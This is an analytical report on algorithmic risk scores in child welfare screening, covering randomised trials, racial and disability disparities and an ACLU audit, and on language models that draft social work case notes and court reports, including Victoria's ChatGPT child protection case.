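| Study | How it compared children | When staff saw the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Together* | Randomised by household | At screening, voluntary | 21% fewer injury visits, narrowly short of significance |
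| Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman | Randomised by team and day | At screening, after a first discussion | Slightly more high-risk investigations; too weak to measure later harm |
| Baron and colleagues | Randomised | Supervisors, on cases needing scrutiny | Fewer later referrals, more placements at the highest risk |
| Allegheny County | Mainly before and after | At screening, with a default for the highest scores | A fading gain in accuracy for investigated children |

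A study's findings depend a good deal on which outcome it measures. The Colorado trial found a benefit in hospital records but almost none in later referrals, so a study that had only the agency's records could have missed a similar benefit. Referrals depend on who sees a child and reports a concern. In Colorado, later referrals from the police fell by 12.5% while those from teachers and other school staff rose by 7.6%, although neither change was significant. An agency that judges its tool by referrals alone may be measuring the reporting habits of local schools rather than harm to children.

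The stage at which staff see a score matters because their powers differ from one stage to the next. A screening team can only send someone to investigate, and it helps mainly by choosing the right response for each family. The supervisor of an open case can press for services or a placement, so a score at that point can do more good and more harm.

The evidence is less clear on whether use should be voluntary. The most promising result for children's health comes from a county where teams could ignore the score, but teams in Douglas County could also ignore it, and there the score seldom changed a decision. No trial has randomly assigned some teams to a default rule and others to voluntary use, and an agency would need that comparison to choose between them.

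The tools' developers had closer ties to some evaluations than to others. Vaithianathan's Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology built the tools in both Colorado counties, and it also supplied the scores and random assignments for the Grimon and Mills trial. Grimon and Mills work at other universities, and Princeton's Center for Health and Wellbeing paid for the project, but the study is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, another of the Allegheny tool's developers. The trial's AEA RCT Registry entry listed an investigator from the Auckland university until the researchers removed that person in September 2022. None of the researchers behind the Douglas County trial had helped to build its tool, and Vaithianathan and colleagues described that evaluation as independent. The Grimon and Mills trial, which had closer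 ties to the developers, has the better result, but it was also better designed to detect one, and its hospital data came from a source the developers did not control.

A repeat of the Colorado trial by an unconnected team would be more informative than further analysis of the same children. It would have to be larger than the first trial. Judging by that trial's precision, about 11,500 children would give an 80% chance of detecting a 21% fall in injury visits at the usual significance threshold, if the fall is real. Few counties could recruit that many quickly. Several of the ten jurisdictions with new federal grants might together reach that number if they tested similar tools, randomised by household and linked their cases to hospital records.

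## What the scores did to racial and other disparities

The fall in injuries in the Colorado trial is an average, so it doesn't show which families the agency visits more often and which it leaves alone. Most research on this question compares Black and white children. In the United States, Black children are 88% more likely than white children to go through an investigation by age 18 and more than twice as likely to enter foster care, according to studies that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. Allegheny County's population is 13.5% Black, yet about half of its neglect referrals involve a Black child, so much of the difference arises before a screener opens a file.

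Asking whether a screening tool is fair can mean asking whether the score itself is biased, whether an agency that simply followed the score would treat two groups unequally, or whether screeners' decisions became more equal once they could see it. The answers can differ because screeners' earlier decisions may have been even more biased than the score, and because screeners may ignore the score in the cases where following it would most widen the gap.

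### Calibration against error rates

Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals about children in group A and 1,000 about children in group B. Courts later remove 150 of the children in group A and 100 of those in group B. A model flags some children as high risk, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later removed | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged, stayed at home | 280 | 140 |
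| Not flagged, later removed | 30 | 40 |
| Not flagged, stayed at home | 570 | 760 |
| Removal rate among flagged children | 30% | 30% |
| Removal rate among unflagged children | 5% | 5% |
| Share of removed children the model missed | 20% | 40% |
| Share of other children the model flagged | 33% | 16% |

The model is equally calibrated for both groups. A flag means a 30% chance of removal in either one, so a screener has no reason to read it differently by group. But the model's error rates differ widely. Among families whose child will stay at home, those in group A are twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B, and among families whose child a court will remove, those in group B are twice as likely to be missed as those in group A.

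The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let r be the base rate of removal in a group of n children, v the positive predictive value of a flag, and m the share of removed children the model misses. The model correctly flags rn(1 − m) children. For each of them it wrongly flags (1 − v)/v others, and (1 − r)n children stay at home, so:

false positive rate = (1 − m) × r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v

If two groups have the same v and the same m but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are of no practical use, such as a model that never errs or one that never correctly flags anyone. A county could flag more children in group B to catch more of the 40 it misses, but then the flagged children in group B would be at lower risk, on average, than those in group A.

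The example assumes that removals reflect danger equally well in both groups. If investigators seek removal more readily from group A when the danger is the same, a flag that predicts removal equally well in both groups overstates the danger in group A. There is evidence that this happens. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 200,000 allegations and found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The paper calls this difference an unwarranted disparity and attributes up to 19% of it to screeners and the rest to investigators.

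Unequal treatment probably does not explain all of the racial disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in which national racial differences in substantiated abuse resemble those in infant mortality and low birth weight, which suggests that poverty puts more Black children at risk of several kinds of harm. In several studies, the gaps in referrals and placements shrank, and sometimes reversed, once researchers adjusted for income. If base rates differ because of both unequal treatment and real differences in risk, equalising investigation rates would leave some children unprotected, while accepting the recorded base rates would carry past discrimination into the score.

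### What the score would have done alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares Allegheny screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child with a score of 15 or more. It uses Version 1 of the tool, with the faulty scores corrected. Between August 2016 and May 2018, the rule would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The screeners investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. Before they had the tool, the gap in their decisions was 11 points.

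Just before the paper appeared, the county told the researchers that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated every calculation with the county's new files:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
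| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Imaginary rule, score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The rule's gap is still more than twice the screeners', so the central finding still holds. The first analysis had also found the rule more accurate than the screeners at predicting removals and new referrals (51% to 46.5%), but the second found it less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%), and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better.

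The choice of threshold also makes the rule look worse than some alternatives. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the tool's display labelled scores at that level high risk and because the rule would then investigate about as many children as the screeners did. The second reason doesn't hold in the corrected data, where the rule would investigate 58% of all children, while the screeners investigated about 47% of Black and white children combined. A fairer test is a stricter rule that investigates only children whose scores qualified for the "mandatory screen-in" label. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of nearly 12 points, which is still well above the screeners' 7.

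In the original data, screeners disagreed with the rule for roughly 35% of Black children and 37% of white children, but the direction of the disagreements differed. For 22% of Black children, screeners closed a referral that the rule would have sent to investigation, and for 13% they investigated one that it would have closed. For white children, the figures were about 18% and 20%. Compared with following the rule, these decisions lowered the investigation rate for Black children by nine points and raised it slightly for white children.

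To learn why, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Most denied deciding by race. Many thought the tool scored families too high if they relied on public services and too low if they paid for private ones, and they corrected for it. One referral scored 20 because of the family's long record, but the screener wanted to close it because the child was already in custody. Five screeners said they took race into account because they believed people report Black families too readily. One described a 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had never reported the family, "because he's white".

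These accounts fit the numbers, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when screeners were using a different version of the tool. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better. If some of the Black children whose high scores the screeners overruled were in danger, closing their referrals reduced the gap by leaving those children in danger. Cheng and colleagues say that separating warranted from unwarranted differences would take more research.

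### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied what happened when real screeners got the tool. They examined 79,725 neglect referrals that Allegheny received between January 2010 and September 2019, excluding those about families with an open case. They counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black child.

Their basic estimate is a difference between two gaps. If B and W are the shares of Black and white referrals that screeners investigated, then:

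change in the gap = (B after − W after) − (B before − W before)

Before August 2016, screeners ordered investigations for a larger share of referrals of Black families than of white families, a gap of 10.9 percentage points. The gap then fell by 3.3 points (95% confidence interval about 1.9 to 4.7), to 7.6. Some of the original gap reflects differences in the referrals, such as the ages and number of the children. After adjusting for these differences and for the risk score, the original gap was 6.4 points, and it fell by 3.1.

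The gap narrowed most, by 6.0 points from 9.2, among referrals that score 18 to 20 on the current version of the model, which the researchers applied to the whole period. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default and so leaves less room for a screener's bias. Their explanation is plausible, but the fault in the first version of the tool weakens it. They write that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found the mandatory label missing from more than two thirds of the referrals that should have carried it. Because screeners often couldn't see the default, it can hardly explain the whole reduction.

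The overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and later widened again, so the 3.3-point reduction is an average over a period in which the effect seems to have weakened. The reduction lasted among high-risk referrals.

Racial gaps also became more similar across the 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, mainly because the extreme gaps disappeared. But a gap calculated from only 20 referrals can be large by chance, so part of the earlier spread may have been noise.

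The tool can't directly affect removals, since investigators don't see the score, but it can change which families they investigate. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that referrals of Black families had been 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a child's removal within three months, and that this gap fell by 1.9 points. Other changes in the county could have caused that fall, so the researchers used a comparison group of referrals that state law requires the county to investigate, which the tool plays no part in screening. From 2015 onwards, the removal gap for this group barely changed, while the gap for neglect referrals fell by about 1.8 points. The difference between the two changes is 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier gap.

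That result is significant only at the 10% level. Its 95% confidence interval ranges from no reduction to closing nearly the whole gap, so it is much less certain than the screening result. The result also depends on nothing else having changed the racial gap for neglect without changing it for abuse. A county effort to keep poor families together might do that, because poverty plays a larger part in neglect cases.

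### Why both findings can be true

Cheng and colleagues found that the tool produced larger disparities than the screeners did, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found that disparities in screeners' decisions shrank after they got the tool. Both findings can be true if screeners did not always follow the score.

Suppose that 30 of 100 referred Black families and 20 of 100 referred white families have high scores. Investigating only those families would produce a gap of 10. Without the tool, screeners investigate 21 of the high-scoring Black families and 12 of the high-scoring white ones, plus 28 lower-scoring families in each group, for totals of 49 and 40 and a gap of 9. If a default then raises the investigation rate to 80% for high-scoring families of both races, the totals become 52 and 44, and the gap falls to 8. The tool narrowed the gap because it led screeners to treat high-scoring white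 families more like high-scoring Black families, while they still used their own judgment for the rest.

The two studies disagree about the size of the change. In the re-analysis by Stapleton and colleagues, the gap fell by only 0.7 points after the tool arrived, compared with 3.3 in the later study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* likewise describes a slight fall in investigations of Black children and a slight rise for white children. Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Stapleton and colleagues count children, while Rittenhouse and colleagues count referrals, so a referral involving five children counts five times in the first study and once in the second. Rittenhouse and colleagues also use a much longer period before the tool and include more than a year of later decisions, made under two newer versions of the model.

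The county commissioned a further evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), the tool and the policy changes around it closed 32% of the screening gap and all of the gap in removals within six months. The county's summary marks neither reduction as statistically significant. The evaluation compared 2015 and early 2016 with October 2019 to March 2021, so most of the later period fell in the pandemic, when schools closed and the mix of people reporting families changed. *Better Together* also found smaller racial gaps in the Colorado trial, but the estimates were imprecise because so few of the children were Black.

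These results make it unlikely that the tool widened the gap in Allegheny's screening decisions. They are stronger evidence for a modest reduction in the gap than for a large one.

### Counting errors by removals

The gap could also shrink because decisions got worse, for instance if screeners stopped investigating Black children who needed help. To check, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted errors before and after the tool was introduced. They treated a referral as a false negative if staff closed it and a child entered foster care within six months. They defined false positives in two ways, as investigations with no placement within six months and as investigations that substantiated no allegation.

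| Share of all neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child entered care | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, but no child entered care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both kinds of error became less common for both races. False negatives fell by 22% for white referrals and 11% for Black ones, which suggests that the tool mostly led screeners to screen in high-risk white families they would previously have screened out. Both kinds of error remain more common in Black referrals, but the table gives shares of all referrals, so some of that difference comes from the larger number of investigations and removals in that group.

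The error counts depend on removal being a reasonable guide to which children needed help. Rittenhouse and colleagues concede that removal decisions can be wrong or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often they are. Suppose screeners close 100 Black and 100 white referrals, each group with 10 children in equal danger, and the agency later removes 8 of the Black children and 5 of the white ones. The records show false negative rates of 8% and 5%, though the screeners made the same number of mistakes in each group. If screeners then halve their mistakes and removal practices stay the same, the rates fall to 4% and 2.5%. The records correctly show that mistakes fell by half, even though the racial gap in both periods comes from removal decisions and not from screening.

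The fall in false negatives doesn't show that screening improved if the agency also became less ready to remove children, and the study's figures suggest that this happened. The tool had no role in screening the referrals that the county must investigate. Among these, the share in which a child entered care within six months still fell, from 5.8% to 4.3% for white referrals and from 10.7% to 8.6% for Black ones. If courts were removing fewer children generally, fewer of the children whom screeners passed over would enter care too, even if screening hadn't improved. The decline among referrals that must be investigated is about as large as the fall in false negatives for white referrals and larger than the fall for Black ones.

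The researchers' best reply is that false negatives fell only among high-risk referrals, where the default applies. But courts remove the children in these referrals most often, so a general decline would be most visible there. The evidence on needless investigations is firmer. Investigations that substantiated nothing became rarer for neglect referrals involving children of both races but more common for referrals that screeners had no choice about, so a general trend can't explain the improvement. Measured by removals, needless investigations also fell overall but rose in the high-risk group, as expected from a rule that sends investigators to more of those families.

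Rittenhouse and colleagues use the same measure to estimate unwarranted disparity. They compare children with the same potential for future maltreatment, defined as whether the child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. Among these children, screeners had been about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate Black referrals, and the gap fell to between 6 and 7 points after the tool was introduced. The tool's model also predicts removal, so decisions that follow the score more closely will tend to look fairer by this measure, whether or not they identify danger better. The researchers got similar results using later investigations as the measure, which gives the finding some support, although Black families may also face more reports and investigations than white families in the same circumstances.

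Two of the paper's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a data consulting company. They disclose this, and the paper appeared in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. Still, researchers with no stake in the tool should repeat the analysis using hospital records instead of removals, as the Colorado trial did.

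Even perfect data on danger wouldn't settle whether a narrower gap is an improvement. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) finds that, nationally, the unwarranted disparity in foster care is five times larger among children with potential for later maltreatment than among other children. The paper suggests that agencies may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes. The disparity shrank between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer Black children who had that potential, which may have exposed those children to more harm. The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether an agency has protected more white children or fewer Black children.

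Errors in recorded race can also hide part of a gap. Baron, Doyle and colleagues found in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* that investigators recorded 8% to 9% of Black and white children as a different race than their families reported, and that these errors concealed about 24% of the unwarranted disparity in placements. If Allegheny's records contain similar errors, its gaps were probably larger than any of these studies report, both before and after the tool was introduced.

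### The ACLU's audit

The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group obtained from the county the weights of a slightly updated Version 2, its training data, and three months of scores from 2021. Their 2023 audit focuses on the model and the choices that its developers had treated as technical.

One of these choices is to show a screener the highest score in the household. When the auditors looked at children's individual scores, the distributions for Black and other children were similar except at scores of 1 and 20. When they applied the county's rules to whole households, 33% of households with a Black member fell under the high-risk protocol, compared with 20% of other households. Family size doesn't explain the difference, because Black households scored higher than other households of the same size. The county had a practical reason for its choice, since its staff had to assess every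 child named in a referral long before the tool existed. But the developers mostly reported the model's accuracy for individual children. When the auditors tested it on households, as the county uses it, it sometimes looked less accurate and more unequal.

The auditors also retrained the model without juvenile probation records, which are among the most contested. Someone had such a record in 27% of Black households, compared with 9% of other households. Leaving these records out lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737, and it reduced the share of affected families labeled high-risk by more than 10%. The auditors conclude that including the records is a policy choice, because accuracy doesn't require it. This is persuasive, because a county needs another reason to count a parent's juvenile record against them if the record adds almost nothing to accuracy.

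Removing the permanent "ever in" variables, such as whether a parent was ever in the county jail, would have narrowed the racial gap only slightly. Among referrals that named five or more people, the full model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without those variables, the gap was still 15.6 points. The remaining variables contain much of the same information, so the county could not eliminate the disparity by removing a few inputs.

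### Families with disabilities

The audited model used three variables from the county's public behavioural health records, which cover mental health and addiction treatment. The auditors compared people in the data whose variables were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had any such record. Scores were zero to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had one.

In the earlier example, the six-year-old's sister scored 16. If that score left out her mother's treatment for depression at a public clinic, including it could add as many as three points, and a score of 19 would make investigation the default. If her mother had seen a private therapist instead, the score would probably have stayed at 16. A parent who expects treatment to raise the score may also avoid it, which would make her children less safe. The auditors found that removing these records, too, barely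 changed the AUC.

A mental illness can affect a parent's ability to care for a child, so a correlation with removal is not surprising. But the nurse's account or a caseworker's visit might show whether a mother's illness is under control or she is in crisis, while the variables record only that someone used a service.

In January 2023, Burke (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the US Justice Department had been scrutinising the Allegheny tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities. According to the same report, carried by ABC17 News, people had filed several civil rights complaints the previous autumn, and two sources said that attorneys in the department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to file. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that a lawyer filed one complaint for a family named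 Hackney, and filed or helped with similar claims involving mental health conditions and addiction for two other Allegheny families. The complaints and the department's interest are reasons to examine the tool, but they do not establish that the county broke the law.

### Oregon's withdrawal and the county's replies

Some agencies have abandoned screening tools over the risk of discrimination. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that Oregon introduced a statewide screening tool inspired by Allegheny's in 2018. The state later dropped an algorithm after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California abandoned plans for a tool partly over racial equity, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note. Both states acted on possible harm rather than a measured rise in disparity of the kind the Allegheny studies looked for, so their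 decisions are weak evidence about the tools' effects. They do show that the public can lose confidence in a tool before anyone has measured its effects, which is a reason for agencies to publish evaluations early.

Allegheny kept its tool. The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published a review of the research that responds to critics in general but doesn't cite the audit. The department argues that the tool should be compared with the alternatives, unaided screeners or manual checklists, and that by this standard it is "reducing, not increasing" racial disparities.

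The county is right to compare screeners' decisions with and without the tool, because those decisions are what affect families, and showing that a model is unequal doesn't show that screeners were less unequal without it. But the review overstates the benefit. It relies on a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, in which the tool cut the screening gap for the highest-risk referrals by 83% and the gap in removals after an investigation by 73%. In the 2026 paper, the reductions are 65% for high-risk referrals and 48% for removals, although the removal figure covers all neglect referrals, including those that staff closed.

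The review cites a California test that compared a model much like Allegheny's with a checklist, the Structured Decision Making form. Of the 7% of children whom the model rated as very high risk, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group chosen by the form. The Colorado and western county analyses lack this direct comparison. The model predicted placements better, but the test doesn't show which method treats Black and white families more equally, because a more accurate prediction of placements also reproduces whatever bias the placements contain.

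The county shows that screeners' decisions became somewhat more equal by race, while the auditors show that the model relies on records that mark some groups far more often than others and add little accuracy. Screeners who correct the model protect families from some of the effect of those records, and the county could remove the least useful ones without giving up the tool. The county's review reports disparities only between Black and white children and offers no comparable evidence on disability. It reports no test of whether investigations of parents with a mental illness rose or fell after August 2016, although the county's data warehouse holds records of publicly funded treatment that such a test could use.

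## Language models that write case notes and court reports

A caseworker who visits a family may see that the mother's depression is under control, but this helps the mother later only if it gets into the file. Supervisors, lawyers and judges know most families mainly through what caseworkers have written. Language models increasingly write the first drafts of these records.

The usual product is an AI transcription tool, which records a conversation and uses a language model to turn it into notes or a summary. British councils, which run social care for children and adults, have adopted these tools quickly. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 councils used the same tool in 2025. Her employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society, published a study of these tools in 17 English and Scottish councils in February 2026. CASCAIDr (2026), a social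 care advice organisation, reports that the institute's researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, between spring and autumn 2025.

### From a recorded visit to a filed note

Suppose the caseworker visiting the six-year-old and his sister puts her phone on the kitchen table and asks their mother for permission to record. The phone may change the conversation before any software runs. Oliver Bruff, who co-wrote the Ada Lovelace study, explained in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, that some children dislike recording devices because they are reminded of police interviews. If the boy goes quiet because of the phone, the transcript won't show the reason, and only the caseworker can notice it. The recording also misses anything silent, such as an empty fridge or the boy's glance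 at his mother before he answers, so these details get into the note only if the caseworker says them aloud or adds them later.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Bruff cited academic evidence that it works less well for people with some accents or speech impediments and for people whose first language isn't English. Social workers in the study found wrong names and passages of "gibberish". Plausible mistakes are harder to spot. If a mother says "I can't leave them with my sister" and the software misses the "t", the transcript will read "I can leave them with my sister". The caseworker might remember what she said, and the mother would recognise the mistake if someone showed her the transcript.

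Next, the language model shortens the transcript. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, so a 450-word note leaves out 95% of it, and the model may keep the wrong 5%. Bruff described a record that mentioned the weather or someone's pets when the social worker wanted it to cover the parents' distressing arguments. The model may also add things. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports that one social worker's tool recorded suicidal thoughts although the client "at no point" mentioned any. She deleted the passage before it reached the file. It is harder to catch a summary that softens what was said. If the boy says he was scared when the flame went big, and the summary says he "expressed some anxiety about cooking", each word is defensible but the summary leaves out the danger. Parker gives the example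 of a slight but persistent gender bias, which a social worker checking one note at a time would probably never see. To find it, someone would have to compare hundreds of notes about mothers and fathers.

Some tools also fit the text into the council's own forms, and some add recommendations, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*. A form has headings, perhaps for worries, strengths and next steps, so the software has to classify each statement. An empty heading looks like an omission, which may make a model more likely to put something under it. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* expresses concern at the study's finding that some workers use AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans. It suggests that the software may then be shaping the details of a decision as well as recording the evidence for it.

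The caseworker then edits the draft. She can delete a false sentence if she recognises it, but nothing in the draft will alert her to an omission, and she may have made two more visits by the time she reads it. Finally, she pastes the note into the case management system, where colleagues will read it as her own account. A supervisor or judge who wasn't at the visit can notice a contradiction or an odd phrase. To find other errors, they would need the recording, which the council may no longer have.

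### Why writing a note is a judgment

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work for the Scottish council of Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that a transcription tool is, crudely, a Dictaphone and a typist. That description is fair only for a tool that transcribes without summarising. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* reports an argument that similar tools in medicine work more like a second clinician in the room than like a stenographer, because they select, filter and reformulate what people said.

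Two notes of the visit to the boy's home show the difference. One reads: "Mother works nights to support the family and arranges for her sister to stay. On some occasions this has broken down." The other reads: "On at least four nights a six-year-old was in sole charge of a two-year-old. He lit a gas stove." Both could be accurate accounts of the same conversation. A supervisor might offer help with childcare next week after reading only the first, but insist on a safety plan that evening after reading only the second. To choose between them, or to write a third that includes all of it, the caseworker has to answer the questions the investigation is meant to answer: how serious the four nights were and whether they are likely to happen again.

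Her choice also affects people who read the note later. A new caseworker may take over the family, or a court may ask two years later whether the mother was warned about the stove. By then the note may be the only evidence. Children also read these files, sometimes as adults trying to understand why they grew up in care.

Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, cited by Browne Jacobson, has pointed out that working on notes can be a chance to reflect on a case. A caseworker who has to explain in her own words why the children are safe tonight may discover that she can't. If she accepts a language model's fluent paragraph saying they are safe, she doesn't have to work out the explanation herself.

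But notes that caseworkers write themselves are also selective, and a tired caseworker typing from memory late at night may not reflect much. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace study said the tools captured things they would have forgotten, and many felt more present in conversations because they weren't looking at a laptop. Parker accepts that a carefully used tool may produce notes as good as a stretched social worker's own, or better. A council could try to keep both the tool's help and the caseworker's reflection by having her write a few sentences on the danger as she sees it before she opens the draft, then compare the two. Douglas County used the same order for its risk score.

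### The doll in the Victorian court report

The best-documented failure, in the Australian state of Victoria, involved ChatGPT rather than a transcription tool. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published the details in September 2024 in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*.

Child protection staff learned that the parents of a young child faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. Within days the staff applied to the Children's Court, which made interim orders removing the child. In about September 2023, a worker used ChatGPT to draft the protection application report, which sets out the risks to a child and helps the court decide on longer-term arrangements.

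Nobody knows exactly what the worker typed into ChatGPT, because employers can see that staff have visited the website but not what they entered. The worker admitted using it to save time and to make the work look more professional, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs, but denied entering names or other identifying details. Colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them how the tool worked. Names also appeared often in the passages that looked machine-written, and OVIC doubted that someone in a hurry would have taken them all out beforehand and put them back afterwards. It concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other personal information about the child, both parents and a carer.

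The report stated that the father had used a particular doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll as a strength because the parents had given the child "age-appropriate toys". It also referred to sexual offending as "alleged misconduct" and praised the parents' care. OVIC treats the doll passage as a failure to understand context. The report's format may have contributed, since these reports include a section on family strengths, and a toy is an obvious thing to list there if the father's use of it is overlooked. Checking that every object in the report existed would not have caught the error, because the doll was real.

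The worker didn't notice the errors, and neither did the team manager who reviewed and signed off the report. About a week after the department submitted it to the court, on the day of a further hearing, a department lawyer read it and was troubled by the strange language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, filed a replacement and told the family. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child. The court had already removed the child on other evidence, which limited the harm, but the same passage in a first application might have done more.

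The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. The signs included American spelling, ornate vocabulary and constant praise. One document described a family home with "mildew creeping up the walls" and "overflowing trash cans", and a reader cannot tell which details the worker saw. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor practice, so ChatGPT use in the 100 cases is only suspected. None appeared to have affected the assessment of risk as badly as the first case.

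Searching for odd language catches only careless use of AI. The worker used ChatGPT in 2023, and a current model asked for plain Australian English would leave fewer clues. In Dumfries and Galloway, managers check that notes are personal to the family and don't look as if AI wrote them. This probably makes the notes more readable, but it also removes the kind of odd language that alerted the lawyer in Victoria.

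OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two of the state's privacy principles. The department had not taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, or to stop staff disclosing it to OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT. Almost 900 employees, nearly 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When the department asked them for examples of how they used such tools, ten replied. The department had issued guidance in October 2023 against entering client information, but OVIC decided that the risks in child protection were too great for guidance alone.

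A secure tool that keeps data under the agency's control would fix only the privacy problem. The department accepted that approved, internal software also puts accuracy at risk when its output is poorly checked.

OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use external text-generating tools at work, and to block ChatGPT and fourteen named alternatives by 5 November 2024. It also required controls to stop staff using Microsoft 365 Copilot, and regular scans for new tools. Under the order's terms, the duties to block and scan ended on 5 November 2026. OVIC's web page about the case mentions no renewal or replacement, but OVIC last updated it in September 2024. The instruction to staff had no end date, and the department can keep its blocks in place without an order. OVIC had allowed for a change of policy within the two years if models became better at understanding context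 or the department could show stronger controls.

### Who checks, and how carefully

The British social workers whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed were mostly enthusiastic. One said AI had halved her workload, and another that she no longer turned on her laptop at weekends. Some had cleared backlogs or had more time to talk to children about things like their day at school. These are substantial benefits in a profession that people leave because of paperwork. However, volunteers for a study of a new tool may like it more than their colleagues do.

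The same social workers differed in how they checked drafts. Some read a draft for two minutes, looking for glaring errors. Others compared it line by line with what they remembered, and a few of these saved no time. No one reported AI errors in their own filed records, but several were worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' records. One described a child's file that contained wrong names and a passage about someone's cat. These errors suggest that some workers check their drafts less well than they believe.

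Councils also disagree about when to use the tools. Some ban them from statutory work, while others use them wherever they can. Dumfries and Galloway uses its tool for initial referral discussions and child planning meetings. Some police forces doubt the accuracy of AI transcription and forbid it in meetings with social workers and children, even though the social worker's council may allow it.

Members of the public care whether someone checks AI-written notes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports an experiment in which English carers read about a social care assessment. In one version the social worker took notes by hand, in another an AI tool wrote a summary that the social worker checked, and in a third the AI tool wrote a summary and no check was mentioned. Ratings were much lower on almost every measure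 in the third version. With a check, the AI version scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether there was enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The carers were judging an imagined request for help, and a parent who could lose a child might want more than an assurance that someone had looked over the summary.

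### Time saved and errors made

Most published figures on time saved come from the organisations that use the tools. Morgan said that staff in an adult protection team in Dumfries and Galloway saved up to nine hours a week during a pilot. The council later trained 1,100 people and had about 300 regular users, so the time saved by those who choose to use the tool may not be typical of the workforce.

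The British government's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) cites a pilot in adult care in Swindon that cut administrative time by 63%. Writing up an assessment took an hour and a half instead of four hours. The assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30, which the government presents as a saving too. Less note-taking can explain some of the drop. Morgan said some staff had spent 30% to 40% of complex meetings taking notes, but removing 40% of a 90-minute conversation would still leave 54 minutes. Unless the old conversations contained a lot of waste, the people being assessed may now have less time to explain their situation.

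Error rates are harder to find. Parker writes that independent, systematic evaluation is lacking and that councils have no detailed information comparing the tools' accuracy or bias. Even a low error rate could matter when a tool is used for many notes. If a council's 300 users each filed ten notes a week, and the tool invented something serious in one note in 200, there would be 15 such notes a week. If the users caught nine in ten, about 75 a year would still reach the files.

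Those numbers are invented, and social workers make mistakes in their own notes too. For a useful test, researchers could record a sample of visits with the families' agreement, and have some workers write their own notes and others edit an AI draft. Independent readers could then compare both sets with the recordings and count omissions and false statements. Few councils have the money for this. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute found that councils mostly measured efficiency, partly because managers had to show a return on the spending.

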